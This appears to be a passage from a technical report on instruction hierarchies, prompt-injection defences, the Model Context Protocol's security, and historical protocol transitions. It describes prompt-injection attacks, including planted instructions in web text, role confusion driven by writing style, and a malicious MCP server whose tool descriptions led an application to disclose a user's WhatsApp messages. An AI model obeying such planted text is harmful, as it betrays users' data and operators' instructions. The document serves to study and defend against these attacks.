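Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the ranking with pairs of instructions that no answer can satisfy together, such as writing entirely in English and entirely in French. In an example of their test from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the system message requires at least ten sentences, while the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. Counting the sentences shows which instruction the model followed. Geng and colleagues also varied the presentation, such as by placing the constraint in a longer passage or repeating the task in both messages.

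In the six models tested, the system and user roles did not reliably determine which instruction the model followed. The models tended to favour certain constraints whichever message contained them, and wording that invoked expertise, authority or majority opinion had more influence than the roles did. These models date from early 2025, and a model might treat a harmless conflict over the length of a blog post more casually than an attempt to steal data. Still, if operators can't rely on the ranking in such a simple case, they have little reason to rely on it in subtler ones.

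A model that passes such tests may still not have learned what the roles mean. In training data, the system message usually comes first and contains the task, so a model can do well by looking for whatever comes first. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang et al., 2025) checked for this by adding harmless general text, such as "You are an AI assistant", to the system message. If a model had learned to treat the whole system message as instructions, it shouldn't matter whether this text came before or after the task. But putting it before the task severely weakened the models' separation of roles. The models gave special status only to the text nearest the beginning.

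This is a practical problem because operators often open a system prompt with general remarks. Training on more varied examples partly corrected the shortcut. Wang and colleagues also changed the numbers that mark each token's position, leaving a gap between the system message and the user's message. The gap marked the boundary independently of the text, so the model relied less on shortcuts.

Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which role models internally assign to a piece of text. Ordinary conversations make this difficult because users mostly ask questions and the model's reasoning mostly sounds like analysis, so the role label and the writing style always agree. Ye and colleagues therefore placed the same web text inside different role markers and trained probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect which markers surrounded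 it. They then applied the probes to text whose style didn't match its markers. Style outweighed the markers, so the models internally represented text that sounded like a user largely as user text, wherever it came from, and gave it the authority of that role.

This helps explain why, in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, planted instructions often worked even without special tokens. It also limits what correct labelling can achieve. An application can correctly put every web page under the tool role, and the model may still treat a sentence on the page as a user request because it reads like one.

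According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the October revision, OpenAI again acknowledged that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* contains a similar admission about Claude. OpenAI's score of 94.1 percent on its hierarchy tests is a large improvement, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5.9 percent chance of succeeding, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 70 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an average over 16 tests is not the success rate of any particular attack, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly repeated attempts increase the risk.

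### Separating instructions from data

Researchers have tried to make the boundary firmer by changing the model's training, its input or the software around it. StruQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in 2024, puts instructions and data into separate parts of the prompt, divided by markers, and deletes any copies of those markers from incoming data. It also trains the model to ignore instructions planted in the data. SecAlign, a successor developed with Meta, uses pairs of answers, one to the real instruction and one to the planted instruction, and trains the model to prefer the first.

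In their developers' tests, StruQ and SecAlign both cut the success rate of simple attacks to around zero. SecAlign also kept the success rate below 15 percent for attacks that a program had optimised against the model. On Llama 3 8B, StruQ lowered a general measure of answer quality by 4.5 percent, while SecAlign did not lower it.

Wu and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 with Instructional Segment Embedding. A model normally looks up the same vector for the word "delete" in a system prompt and on a web page. Their method adds a second learned vector to every token that marks the token's role. An attacker can't forge this signal by typing, and it doesn't fade over a long message, as a marker at the beginning might. It raised average accuracy under attack by up to 18.7 percent on a test of the hierarchy. But a developer has to build the signal into the model, and the model still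 has to learn in training what the signal means. Also, if an application pastes a web page into the user's message, every word of the page gets the vector for the user role.

Most such defences looked much weaker once attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, among them StruQ and a later version of SecAlign. They designed attacks for each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, although most had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. The researchers had ample computing time and knew which defence they faced, which won't be true of every real attacker. But it is sensible to assume that someone will put this much effort into attacking a widely used product.

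CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send Bob a file. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and extracts the address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. A planted instruction in the notes can't add a step, because the model that chose the steps never saw the notes.

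The notes could still contain a false address. CaMeL therefore checks each tool call against a policy, such as one that allows a file to go only to people who already have access to it. Someone has to write these policies, and strict ones will interrupt the user with requests for approval. On AgentDojo, the simulated test of working agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defence. The design is least suited to open-ended requests, such as doing whatever the latest email asks, because nobody can write out the steps before reading the email. It also doesn't prevent a planted sentence from distorting a summary, since that requires no forbidden tool call.

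### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy. In computer security, this is a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who lacks them. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

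One suggestion for limiting the damage, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that opens a stranger's email would then lose access to any tools that strangers shouldn't control. The rule is simple and doesn't depend on detecting an attack. It is also restrictive, since the assistant could read a supplier's invoice but not then pay it.

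David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, and against products marketed as stopping prompt injection altogether. Operators should keep logs, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong choice.

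CaMeL is the best answer to the comparison with SQL, because it keeps the user's request apart from the meeting notes, much as programmers keep a database command apart from the contents of a form. David C would probably accept much of this, since he cited the CaMeL paper, by Debenedetti and colleagues, as one of the first major publications on preventing the problem through design. Developers can now guarantee which tools run, and with what data, for tasks whose steps are known in advance, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that a model reading hostile text will summarise it honestly.

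A more optimistic reply is that the guarantee isn't necessary. Companies employ people who can be deceived by a false invoice, and they manage the risk with spending limits and second signatures. The same precautions should work for models, and they are close to what David C recommends. However, a trick that fools a model can be repeated against every company that uses it, while one that fools an employee may not fool the next. Better training still helps because it makes such tricks harder to find, but it can't replace the limits.

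### How firmly the roles are locked in

OpenAI has changed the hierarchy several times without needing anyone else's agreement. It split the platform level in two and moved rules between levels. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision of the Spec in August 2026, ten weeks before the October one. But OpenAI rearranged only the levels at which it alone writes. Operators and users have kept their places since 2024, and other companies' software depends on those places.

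The labels are also somewhat locked in. Many applications put the operator's instructions in a message labelled "system", because that was the only choice in 2023. When OpenAI introduced the developer role, its newer models treated operators' system messages as developer messages. Nobody had to rewrite an application, so developers had little reason to stop using the old label.

The order of authority follows commercial relationships. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's description, the company sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. An operator accepts the model developer's usage policies and a customer accepts the operator's terms, but a web page's author hasn't agreed to any terms. An agency that sells a booking assistant needs to know that customers can't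 cancel its instructions. If a model developer put users above operators, it would have to renegotiate what operators are paying for, which would be much harder than retraining a model.

Both companies also let anyone copy their documents without permission, so a new developer can easily adopt the same roles. If *When Context Gets Root* is right about logged conversations, some models will learn the ranking even when their developers haven't chosen it. Reversing it would then mean training against a pattern found throughout the available data.

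The roles fit less well when an agent works with many people. Suppose an assistant is arranging a meeting for its user and reads emails from the user's manager, a client and another company's AI agent. The user would probably want the manager's request for a later time to count for more than the client's but less than the user's own. However, all three emails arrive as tool results with no authority, and the hierarchy has no level for a manager or a client.

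Both developers currently leave such cases to the model's judgement. OpenAI asks it to consider how much trust each source deserves. A file of instructions for AI agents in a programmer's current project deserves more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. Anthropic defines operators and users by their role in the conversation, regardless of what they are, so another AI agent can be Claude's user. These rules are sensible, but the model often has to infer who is who from the text itself. If it gives weight to an email because it appears to come from the manager, it can be fooled by a fake sender, just like a person who trusts the From line.

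More levels would help only to a point, because people in an organisation have authority over different things. A manager may be able to move a meeting but not see an employee's medical records, while someone in human resources may be able to see the records but not move the meeting. Permissions for particular people and actions can express this, and ordinary software can enforce them before a tool runs. An operator can add these permissions without changing the system and user roles, so the old ranking could remain long after operators had stopped relying on it for the most important decisions.

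## Tool-call formats and the Model Context Protocol

Tool use can involve three conventions. One is the format in which the model writes a call, which software must be able to read to check the call before running it. Another governs the messages between an application and the company that runs the model. The third, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, covers only the connection between an application and its tools. Developers can replace any one of these and keep the others, so each could become permanent independently.

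### One call from start to finish

Suppose a shop's AI assistant uses a courier's tracking tool, and a customer asks where parcel A123 is. The shop's application contains an MCP client, a component that connects to the courier's MCP server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns the tool's name, `track_parcel`; a plain-English description, such as "Find the current location of a parcel"; and a schema, which defines the tool's inputs. The only input here is a piece of text called `parcel_id`.

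The application sends all this to the model's provider along with the customer's message, and the provider turns it into tokens for the model to read. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, points out that providers insert tool definitions in proprietary ways, so the shop's programmers can't see exactly what the model receives. If the description fits the question, the model writes something like this:

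`{"name": "track_parcel", "arguments": {"parcel_id": "A123"}}`

So far the model has produced only text, which the provider's software recognises as a tool call and passes to the shop's application. The application can check that the input fits the schema and that this customer is allowed to see this parcel. The client then sends the request to the courier's server, which looks up the parcel and returns "Out for delivery in Leeds". The application adds that line to the conversation as a tool result, and the model runs again to write the reply.

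| Convention | What it connects | Who has to act to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained call format | The model and the software that runs it | The model's developer and anyone who hosts the model |
| Message interface | The application and the model's provider | Providers and application programmers |
| MCP | The application and its tools | The makers of applications and of tools |

Like a chat template, the tool-call format a model is trained on is hard to change in that model but easier to replace in the next one. Hosting software can also convert the format before an application sees it. That software also has to keep forged tool markers out of untrusted text, and the standard tokenizer option for this often fails.

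### Whether strict JSON makes models worse

OpenAI added function calling, its name for tool calls, to its interface in June 2023, and JSON became the usual format for the arguments. One missing quotation mark can make a whole JSON request unreadable. Providers can prevent such errors with constrained decoding, in which software rules out every next token that would break the schema. Once the model has written `"parcel_id":`, for example, the value has to begin with a quotation mark. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that, on its own test, a new version of GPT-4o followed complex schemas 93 percent of the time through training alone and 100 percent with constrained decoding. The guarantee covers only the form of the request, so a valid call can still contain the wrong parcel number.

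*Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues, found that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in a strict format, though the format sometimes improved classification. Part of the problem was the order of the fields. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer. dottxt, a company that makes constrained decoding software, reran the reasoning tests on Llama 3 8B with more closely matched prompts and found that the structured answers did slightly better. The company had a commercial interest in that result, but its objection to the original prompts was fair, because a comparison that changes both the prompt and the format can't isolate the effect of the format.

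JSON has a more specific drawback when the argument is itself a program. Quotation marks and line breaks inside a JSON string need escaping, so the model has to follow JSON's rules and the programming language's at the same time. The developer of Aider, a coding tool, found in 2024 that several models wrote worse code when they had to wrap it in JSON. All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can reason before they begin the structured part, and the format can do little harm in a request as short as the parcel lookup.

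An alternative is to let the model write code that calls the tools. If a customer has 20 parcels, a model using JSON writes 20 requests and reads 20 results. With code, it can write a short program that looks up all 20 and reports only the late ones. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, compared the approaches on 17 models and found success rates up to 20 percent higher with code. In late 2025, both Cloudflare and Anthropic described ways to call MCP tools from code. In Anthropic's example, a favourable case, this cut the tokens the model had to process from 150,000 to 2,000, because the model loaded only the tool definitions it needed, and data passed between tools without going through the model.

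If the model writes code, the operator has to run it in a sandbox (an environment with restricted access) and still check each tool call inside the program. The courier doesn't need to change anything, since its server receives the same MCP request either way. The JSON call format could therefore disappear while MCP stayed in place.

### The interface everyone copied

OpenAI's Chat Completions interface takes a list of messages and returns the next one. Much of the industry copied it, so customers could switch providers without rewriting their applications, but nobody had written a full specification. In December 2025, Willison wrote in *34 posts tagged “standards”* that there were dozens of slightly incompatible implementations and that he wished for a written standard with a test suite.

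Ronacher argues that a list of messages is a poor description of what the model and provider do. With Chat Completions, the application resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the application will have sent 1,275,000 tokens by the fiftieth turn, for a conversation 50,000 tokens long. The visible messages are also incomplete. Some providers hide the model's reasoning or search results and return an encrypted block, which the application must send back to continue the conversation.

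OpenAI's newer Responses interface can keep the history on its own servers so that the application doesn't have to resend it. The server's record can then differ from the application's, and Ronacher has seen conversations get stuck and become impossible to repair. Open Responses, published in January 2026, is a vendor-neutral specification based on that interface. Its launch partners included OpenRouter, Hugging Face and the makers of several popular programs for running models. Willison had hoped for a standard based on Chat Completions because so many products already used it, but accepted that Responses suited newer models better because its design allows for reasoning. At launch, Open Responses had tests for servers but none for client software.

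Ronacher warned two months earlier that a standard for message interfaces could lock in the faults of the current ones. That risk seems real but moderate. A company such as OpenRouter can accept one interface and translate it into another, so an application doesn't have to change whenever a provider does. Translation works well for visible messages but less well for hidden reasoning and stored histories, which each provider handles differently. Customers who rely on those will find it harder to switch providers.

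### MCP from 2024 to 2025

Without a shared protocol, every application needs its own connector for every tool, so ten applications and 100 tools would need up to 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of 110. MCP has the increasing returns that Arthur described, because each new server makes it more useful to application makers and each new application makes it more useful to tool makers.

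The November 2024 MCP specification had no standard way to check who was calling. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) leaves authentication (establishing who someone is) and authorization (deciding what they may do) out of the core specification and lets clients and servers devise their own. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this omission to MCP's origins as a way to link programs on one computer. A tool that a user starts on their own laptop, and that nobody else can reach, has little need for a login. The lack of a standard became a problem as people put servers on the internet.

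The next revision, in March 2025, introduced an authorization framework based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account elsewhere without handing over a password. It also introduced a new way of carrying messages over the web, labels for marking a tool as read-only or destructive, and batching, which allows several requests in one message (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The maintainers removed batching twelve weeks later, in the June 2025 revision, which also added structured results and gave clients a way to find the right authorization service for a given server (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025).

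The November 2025 revision set up a formal governance structure (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and introduced an experimental feature for long-running tasks. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Willison lists its founding platinum members as AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, at $350,000 each. The donation meant Anthropic's rivals could build on MCP with less fear that Anthropic would change it to suit itself.

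Programmers didn't adopt each revision immediately. In January, Stack Overflow (2026) said the June 2025 version was more widely implemented than the November one, and advised people building servers to check which version their clients supported.

### The break of July 2026

The protocol's largest revision came out on 28 July 2026. In the previous version, a client had to identify itself before calling a tool, and the server replied with a session number that every later request had to include. Only the machine that issued the number had a record of the session, so a company that ran a server on several machines had to send each client back to the same machine or give all its machines a shared record of sessions.

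The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog illustrates the change with a search for otters:

| | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The client introduces itself and receives a session number | Nothing required |
| The search request | Contains the session number, the tool's name and the word "otters" | Contains the protocol version, the client's name and abilities, the tool's name and the word "otters" |
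| Which machine can answer | The one that issued the number, unless the machines share records | Any of them |

A server can still keep track of something such as a shopping basket by giving it a number and returning that number in a tool result, which the model then supplies in later calls. The maintainers found this often worked better than a hidden session, because the model could see the number and use it with other tools. Questions to the user work similarly. If a tool needs permission to delete three files, the server returns the question, and the client resends the original request with the user's answer.

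The new version also repeats the tool's name in the header of each web request, so that network equipment can route or block the request without reading the body. The two copies could differ, like the two sender addresses in an email, so MCP requires servers to reject the request if they don't match.

The conventions affect one another. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) now recommends that servers list their tools in the same order every time, partly because the list becomes part of the model's input. If the order changed, the provider couldn't reuse the computation it had stored for the beginning of the conversation.

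The maintainers called the change a clean break and said they did not intend breaking changes to be the norm. A new policy divides features into active, deprecated and removed. Anyone proposing to deprecate a feature must document a migration path or state that none is necessary, and the feature must normally remain for at least twelve months. Zuplo, which sells software for managing interfaces, notes a 90-day exception for security problems. It adds that the maintainers deleted sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first.

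Three features are deprecated under the policy. One let a server ask the application's model to generate text, and programmers should now contact a model provider directly. An older way of carrying messages over the web, which the maintainers replaced in March 2025, is also listed as deprecated. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement gives it another year, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) registry of deprecated features gives it three months from the date the policy became final. The registry also records that nobody has yet removed a feature under the policy.

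### Counting open servers

Authorization is still optional in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends the OAuth rules for web-based servers that support authorization. Several groups have tried to measure what operators do in practice.

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* looked for MCP servers in 2025 with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) used the company's own scanner over four days in April 2026. Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 candidates from Shodan and a similar service, then kept those that responded correctly to an MCP greeting. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) combined eleven sources, including software registries and certificate records.

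| Survey | Live servers found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 1,862 | All 119 in a hand-checked sample listed their tools without authentication |
| Censys | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used a fixed key or token |
| Padilla | 640 | 91.8% of the 414 tested had no OAuth |

Zhou and colleagues provide the most useful estimate because they separate servers with no protection from those that use something other than OAuth. In their survey, about 70 percent of servers had no OAuth, but well under half had no authentication. Similarly, Padilla's 91.8 percent doesn't mean that nine in ten servers were open to everyone. All the surveys may also overstate the problem, since a server that requires a password before returning any information is harder to recognise as an MCP server. On the other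 hand, they don't cover servers inside company networks.

Open servers can be harmless. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database, which let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Censys sorted servers by the names of their tools, without running any, and put 687 in a category for controlling computers. About 90 had tools whose names indicated that they ran commands. Censys thought that one server, apparently full of a company's secret keys, was probably a decoy.

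Many servers also don't last. Padilla found that 41.6 percent of the servers confirmed in one scan were gone three days later. Short-lived experiments hinder changes to MCP less than permanent services would, so the number of servers on the internet overstates the installed base.

Authentication doesn't help much if the operator sets it up badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. In 96.6 percent of them, the flaws involved automatic registration, which lets a new application sign itself up with the server. The researchers could test only servers that offered this feature, so the figure doesn't describe all servers with OAuth. The July revision deprecated automatic registration in favour of a published document describing each application, but kept it available for services that don't yet support the replacement.

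People are already looking for MCP servers. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) found repeated searches for them in 14 days of logs from a small, ordinary web host that had none.

### The NSA's assessment and tool descriptions

In its May 2026 assessment, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency compares MCP to early web protocols, which also spread with a "flexible and underspecified design" that left security to implementers. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the specification recommends but doesn't require rules for when access tokens must expire. The agency also found that many implementations kept poor logs or none.

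The comparison with email is fair, except that email's designers had no ready-made way to check a sender, while OAuth was more than a decade old when Anthropic released MCP. The maintainers added OAuth within five months. The July revision, published after the NSA's report, removed protocol sessions and tightened the OAuth rules, for example by forbidding clients from reusing one authorization service's credentials with another, but it left authorization optional.

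Some of the NSA's concerns would remain even if every server required a login. The server's owner writes the description of each tool, and that text goes straight into the model's input. A dishonest owner can use it to influence the model, including how it uses tools from other servers. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an application to both a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious server, whose tool descriptions led the application to disclose the user's messages without asking the user. Authentication can't prevent this kind of prompt injection, because the user has chosen to connect to the malicious server.

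Approval at installation offers limited protection. A server can change its descriptions or abilities later, and the NSA found that users often receive no notice when it does. Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, so that a call meant for one reaches the other. The labels MCP added in March 2025 don't solve these problems. The server's owner decides whether to mark a tool as read-only, so users can rely on the label only as far as they trust the owner.

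An operator can reduce these risks with ordinary software. The application can record approved tool descriptions and ask for approval again if one changes, or separate tools that read private data from tools that send data out. The NSA recommends treating every tool result as untrusted, running tools with as few permissions as possible and logging each call. A company can take these measures on its own, without a new version of MCP, but the protocol doesn't require any of them.

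### The dispute over local servers

An application can start an MCP server on the same computer by running a command stored in the application's settings, then exchange messages with it directly. In 2026 OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical design flaw. If an application lets an outsider change those settings, the outsider can choose which command the computer runs. OX, which sells security products, reported ten vulnerabilities in applications built on MCP and said it had run commands on six live platforms. It asked Anthropic to change the official software libraries, for instance by allowing only commands on an approved list.

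Anthropic declined. OX says the company replied that the behaviour was intended and that application developers were responsible for checking what went into the settings. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic as saying the design "does represent a secure default", and reports similar answers from the makers of other affected software. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy also lists some behaviour of local servers as intentional. However, the security company Cantina notes that the project requires applications that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get explicit approval first.

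Anthropic is right that starting a program is the whole purpose of this feature, and that an application shouldn't let strangers write its settings. An approved list wouldn't be a complete fix either, since one of the ten vulnerabilities OX listed was a way around one. But OX makes a good case for putting the protection in the official libraries. A safer default there would reach many applications at once, whereas OX had to contact projects one by one, in more than 30 disclosures. C's `gets` function likewise remained a danger for as long as the standard library offered it.

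OX's estimate of the scale, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, is less convincing. Download counts overstate the number of vulnerable systems, because the same program may download a library thousands of times during automatic testing, and many applications give outsiders no access to their settings. The vulnerabilities in named products are much stronger evidence than this estimate.

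### Lock-in and repair

MCP has a large and growing installed base. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the official libraries, four times as many as at the start of the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, but they suggest that a lot of software depends on MCP. Thousands of organisations write the clients and servers, so no company can replace them all at once, though it can replace its own tokenizer or chat template.

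Even so, the July revision shows that the maintainers can still change the core of the protocol. They published a release candidate ten weeks ahead so that programmers could test it, and four official libraries supported the new version on release day. The people who maintain those libraries do much of the work, so other programmers don't have to rewrite the protocol by hand. But PPC Land (2026), which covers digital advertising, reported that advertising companies would still have to rebuild servers that depended on sessions.

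Old and new versions can also coexist more easily than IPv4 and IPv6. Each request now includes its protocol version, a server can list the versions it supports, and one program can support several. A company can put an adapter in front of an old server without needing a scarce resource such as an IPv4 address. The adapter may lose some information, but for a simple lookup such as the parcel tool it has very little to convert.

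Models might make some changes easier still. API Evangelist (2026) discusses a suggestion that changing a tool may not break anything if a model is using it, because the model can read the new description and adapt. It rejects both a simple yes and a simple no. A model could probably cope if the courier renamed `parcel_id` to `tracking_number`. The software that carries the request, however, is less adaptable. In July the maintainers changed the error code for a missing resource from −32002 to −32602, and any client that checked for the old code needed an update.

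It is hard to tell how quickly operators have moved to newer versions. Censys found that 89.4 percent of servers reported the March 2025 version, which was already two revisions out of date. But under the old handshake, a server that supported several versions would normally accept the one the client proposed, so the figure may partly reflect the version Censys requested.

The maintainers' promise of stability will probably increase lock-in. Companies can now build on MCP with more confidence, so more of them will, and each one makes another breaking change more disruptive. Sessions were about 20 months old when the maintainers removed them, and removing something equally basic after ten years would be much harder.

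Optional authorization is more likely to cause lasting trouble than any message format. Requiring it would cut off every open server, including harmless demonstrations, and would make little sense for programs that run on the user's own computer. The maintainers could limit the requirement to servers on the internet, but they can't force operators to upgrade, so much depends on whether the most popular applications keep connecting to servers without authorization.

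## How entrenched conventions have been replaced

Engineers have replaced conventions that were much older than MCP's sessions and built into far more equipment. Each method they used depended on particular conditions, so one that worked for a telephone network may not work for email.

### A fixed date: the ARPANET in 1983

The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, originally used a protocol called NCP, which couldn't connect one network to another. By the 1970s ARPA was also funding radio and satellite networks. TCP/IP, the set of protocols that includes the Internet Protocol, could connect them all. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) required every organisation on the network to start work on TCP/IP by January 1982 and finish by 1 January 1983, when NCP would stop working.

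In the meantime, machines that ran both protocols would relay mail, files and remote logins between machines that ran only one. Postel estimated the load on these relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only machines by the number of TCP-only machines. An even split of the network's 200 machines would have given 100 × 100, or 10,000. Postel expected most machines to run both protocols for a while, so his projected peak was only 85 × 45, or 3,825, in September 1982. He admitted the projection was speculative, but the reasoning holds for any such change, because a machine that runs both protocols never needs a relay.

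Cerf (2009) recalls in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* that he spent almost five years getting programmers to write TCP/IP for as many operating systems as possible before pushing for a mandatory switch from NCP. During 1982, the network's managers turned NCP off twice to show that they could.

Many machines were late anyway. Smallberg (1982), in *Who talks TCP?*, tried to contact every machine on the network's official list shortly before the deadline, and Smallberg (1983), in a later survey of the same name, did so again seven weeks after it:

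| Date of survey | Machines listed | Accepted remote logins over TCP | Accepted mail over TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1982 | 315 | 83 (26%) | 63 (20%) |
| 22 February 1983 | 325 | 190 (58%) | 178 (55%) |

These figures understate progress, because 70 of the machines on the February list were down or unreachable. Of the 255 that Smallberg could reach, about 75 percent accepted logins over TCP.

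Enforcement was also more flexible than the story of a single switchover day suggests. Fidelman (2013), in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*, quotes Andy Malis, who wrote a simple filter that dropped NCP packets and kept a list of machines allowed to use NCP for longer. Haverty (2009), in the *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* thread, remembers no disasters and says that the operators could easily have reversed the change, though they didn't advertise this. In the 2013 discussion, Braden recalls that almost nothing happened at UCLA, whose central computer had been running TCP/IP for years, while the operations manager at another institute worked around the clock for several days to fix bugs.

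A deadline was feasible because the ARPANET had only a few hundred machines and the US Defense Department paid for it. Haverty says the pressure to switch came from the department's communications agency, which ran the network and wanted to test TCP/IP there before the armed forces depended on it. Haverty thinks the switch probably wouldn't have happened without that pressure. IPv6 has had no comparable operator pushing for its adoption.

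### A separate channel for telephone signals

The American telephone network used signalling tones that callers could imitate to make free calls, but the tones also had other faults that cost the telephone companies money. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Bell System Technical Journal, 1978), written by the engineers who replaced the tones, mentions fraud only briefly and gives more space to speed and capacity. Each link in a call took one or two seconds to set up, so a long-distance call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect. Every voice line also needed its own signalling equipment at both ends.

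In 1922 Bell began testing a separate channel for the signals, with one telegraph circuit carrying them for 30 voice lines. A system of this kind ran between New York and Philadelphia through the 1940s. Such systems did not spread widely because the mechanical parts were expensive to maintain and few routes had enough lines to justify the cost. Engineers considered a separate channel again in the 1950s but rejected it as too costly and difficult. Bell had invested heavily in its existing switches, which worked well with tones.

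Electronic switches changed the economics in the early 1960s. They were controlled by computers, which could exchange data directly, and Bell was going to install them anyway. The first link opened in May 1976 between Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. Bell planned to cover about 80 percent of the lines between its long-distance exchanges by 1985. To get there sooner, it also planned to adapt about half of one older type of exchange, of which there were 164 at the end of 1976, according to *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling: 4A Toll Crossbar Application*.

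Bell could do this because it owned the exchanges at both ends of the line and made much of the equipment. Customers kept the same telephones. The company itself benefited from faster connections, less fraud and new services such as automated collect calls. But Telephone World's *telephone signaling system technologies past present* reports that tones remained in limited use in the United States and Canada until the early 2000s, and that an international version is still widespread.

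SS7, a later version of the separate-channel system, was designed on the assumption that everyone on the signalling network was a trustworthy telephone company. In 2014 researchers showed that someone with access to that network could locate mobile phones and intercept calls. Separating control from data kept ordinary callers off the signalling network, but the network still needed a way to check who was sending commands.

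### Browsers and HTTPS

Websites and browsers originally communicated through HTTP, which has no encryption, so anyone who controls part of the network between them can read or alter a page. HTTPS adds encryption and a certificate that identifies the site. It dates from the mid-1990s, but 20 years later most web pages still used HTTP. A site owner had to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it, mainly to protect visitors, who rarely noticed when a site lacked one. Browsers also showed an alarming warning for an expired certificate but none for an unencrypted page, which made HTTPS look riskier in that respect.

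Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, removed most of the cost in December 2015 by offering free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. Browser makers meanwhile made it less attractive to stay with HTTP. Google's Chrome moved in stages:

| Date | Change in Chrome |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | HTTP sites can no longer ask for a visitor's location |
| January 2017 | "Not secure" label on HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card numbers |
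| October 2017 | The same label on any HTTP page where the visitor types something |
| July 2018 | The same label on all HTTP pages |

Let's Encrypt reported that HTTPS accounted for 58 percent of page loads worldwide in June 2017 and 81 percent in February 2020. In the United States the share rose from 64 to 91 percent. Google's figures for Chrome, which vary by operating system, rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020 and have changed little since.

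Sites had other reasons to adopt HTTPS besides the warnings. Google had begun to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and browsers offered HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol, only over encrypted connections. The order of the steps probably mattered too. If Chrome had labelled every HTTP page in 2015, people would have seen the warning on most of the web and learned to ignore it. By waiting until HTTPS was common, Google made the remaining HTTP sites look unusual. In October 2025, Google announced plans for Chrome to ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS, starting in October 2026.

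This method requires a gatekeeper that the other parties depend on. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers, and a site that drives away Chrome users loses much of its audience. Google and Yahoo have similar power over bulk email senders.

### Converters between two kinds of current

A translation layer, which converts between the old form and the new one, can start a replacement without anyone having to reject the old form. Thomas Edison's first power station, which opened in New York in 1882, supplied direct current (DC), which flows in one direction. At the station's low voltage, copper cables became too expensive beyond about a mile. Alternating current (AC) reverses direction many times a second, and transformers can raise its voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again at the other end.

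Many engineers in the 1890s expected AC to displace DC soon. *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* (Millard, 1992) explains why it didn't. Cities already had dense DC networks, local governments wanted to keep their own small power stations, and DC motors were better for trams and lifts. Even the AC power station at Niagara Falls, often described as AC's victory, sold most of its power to customers who converted it to DC.

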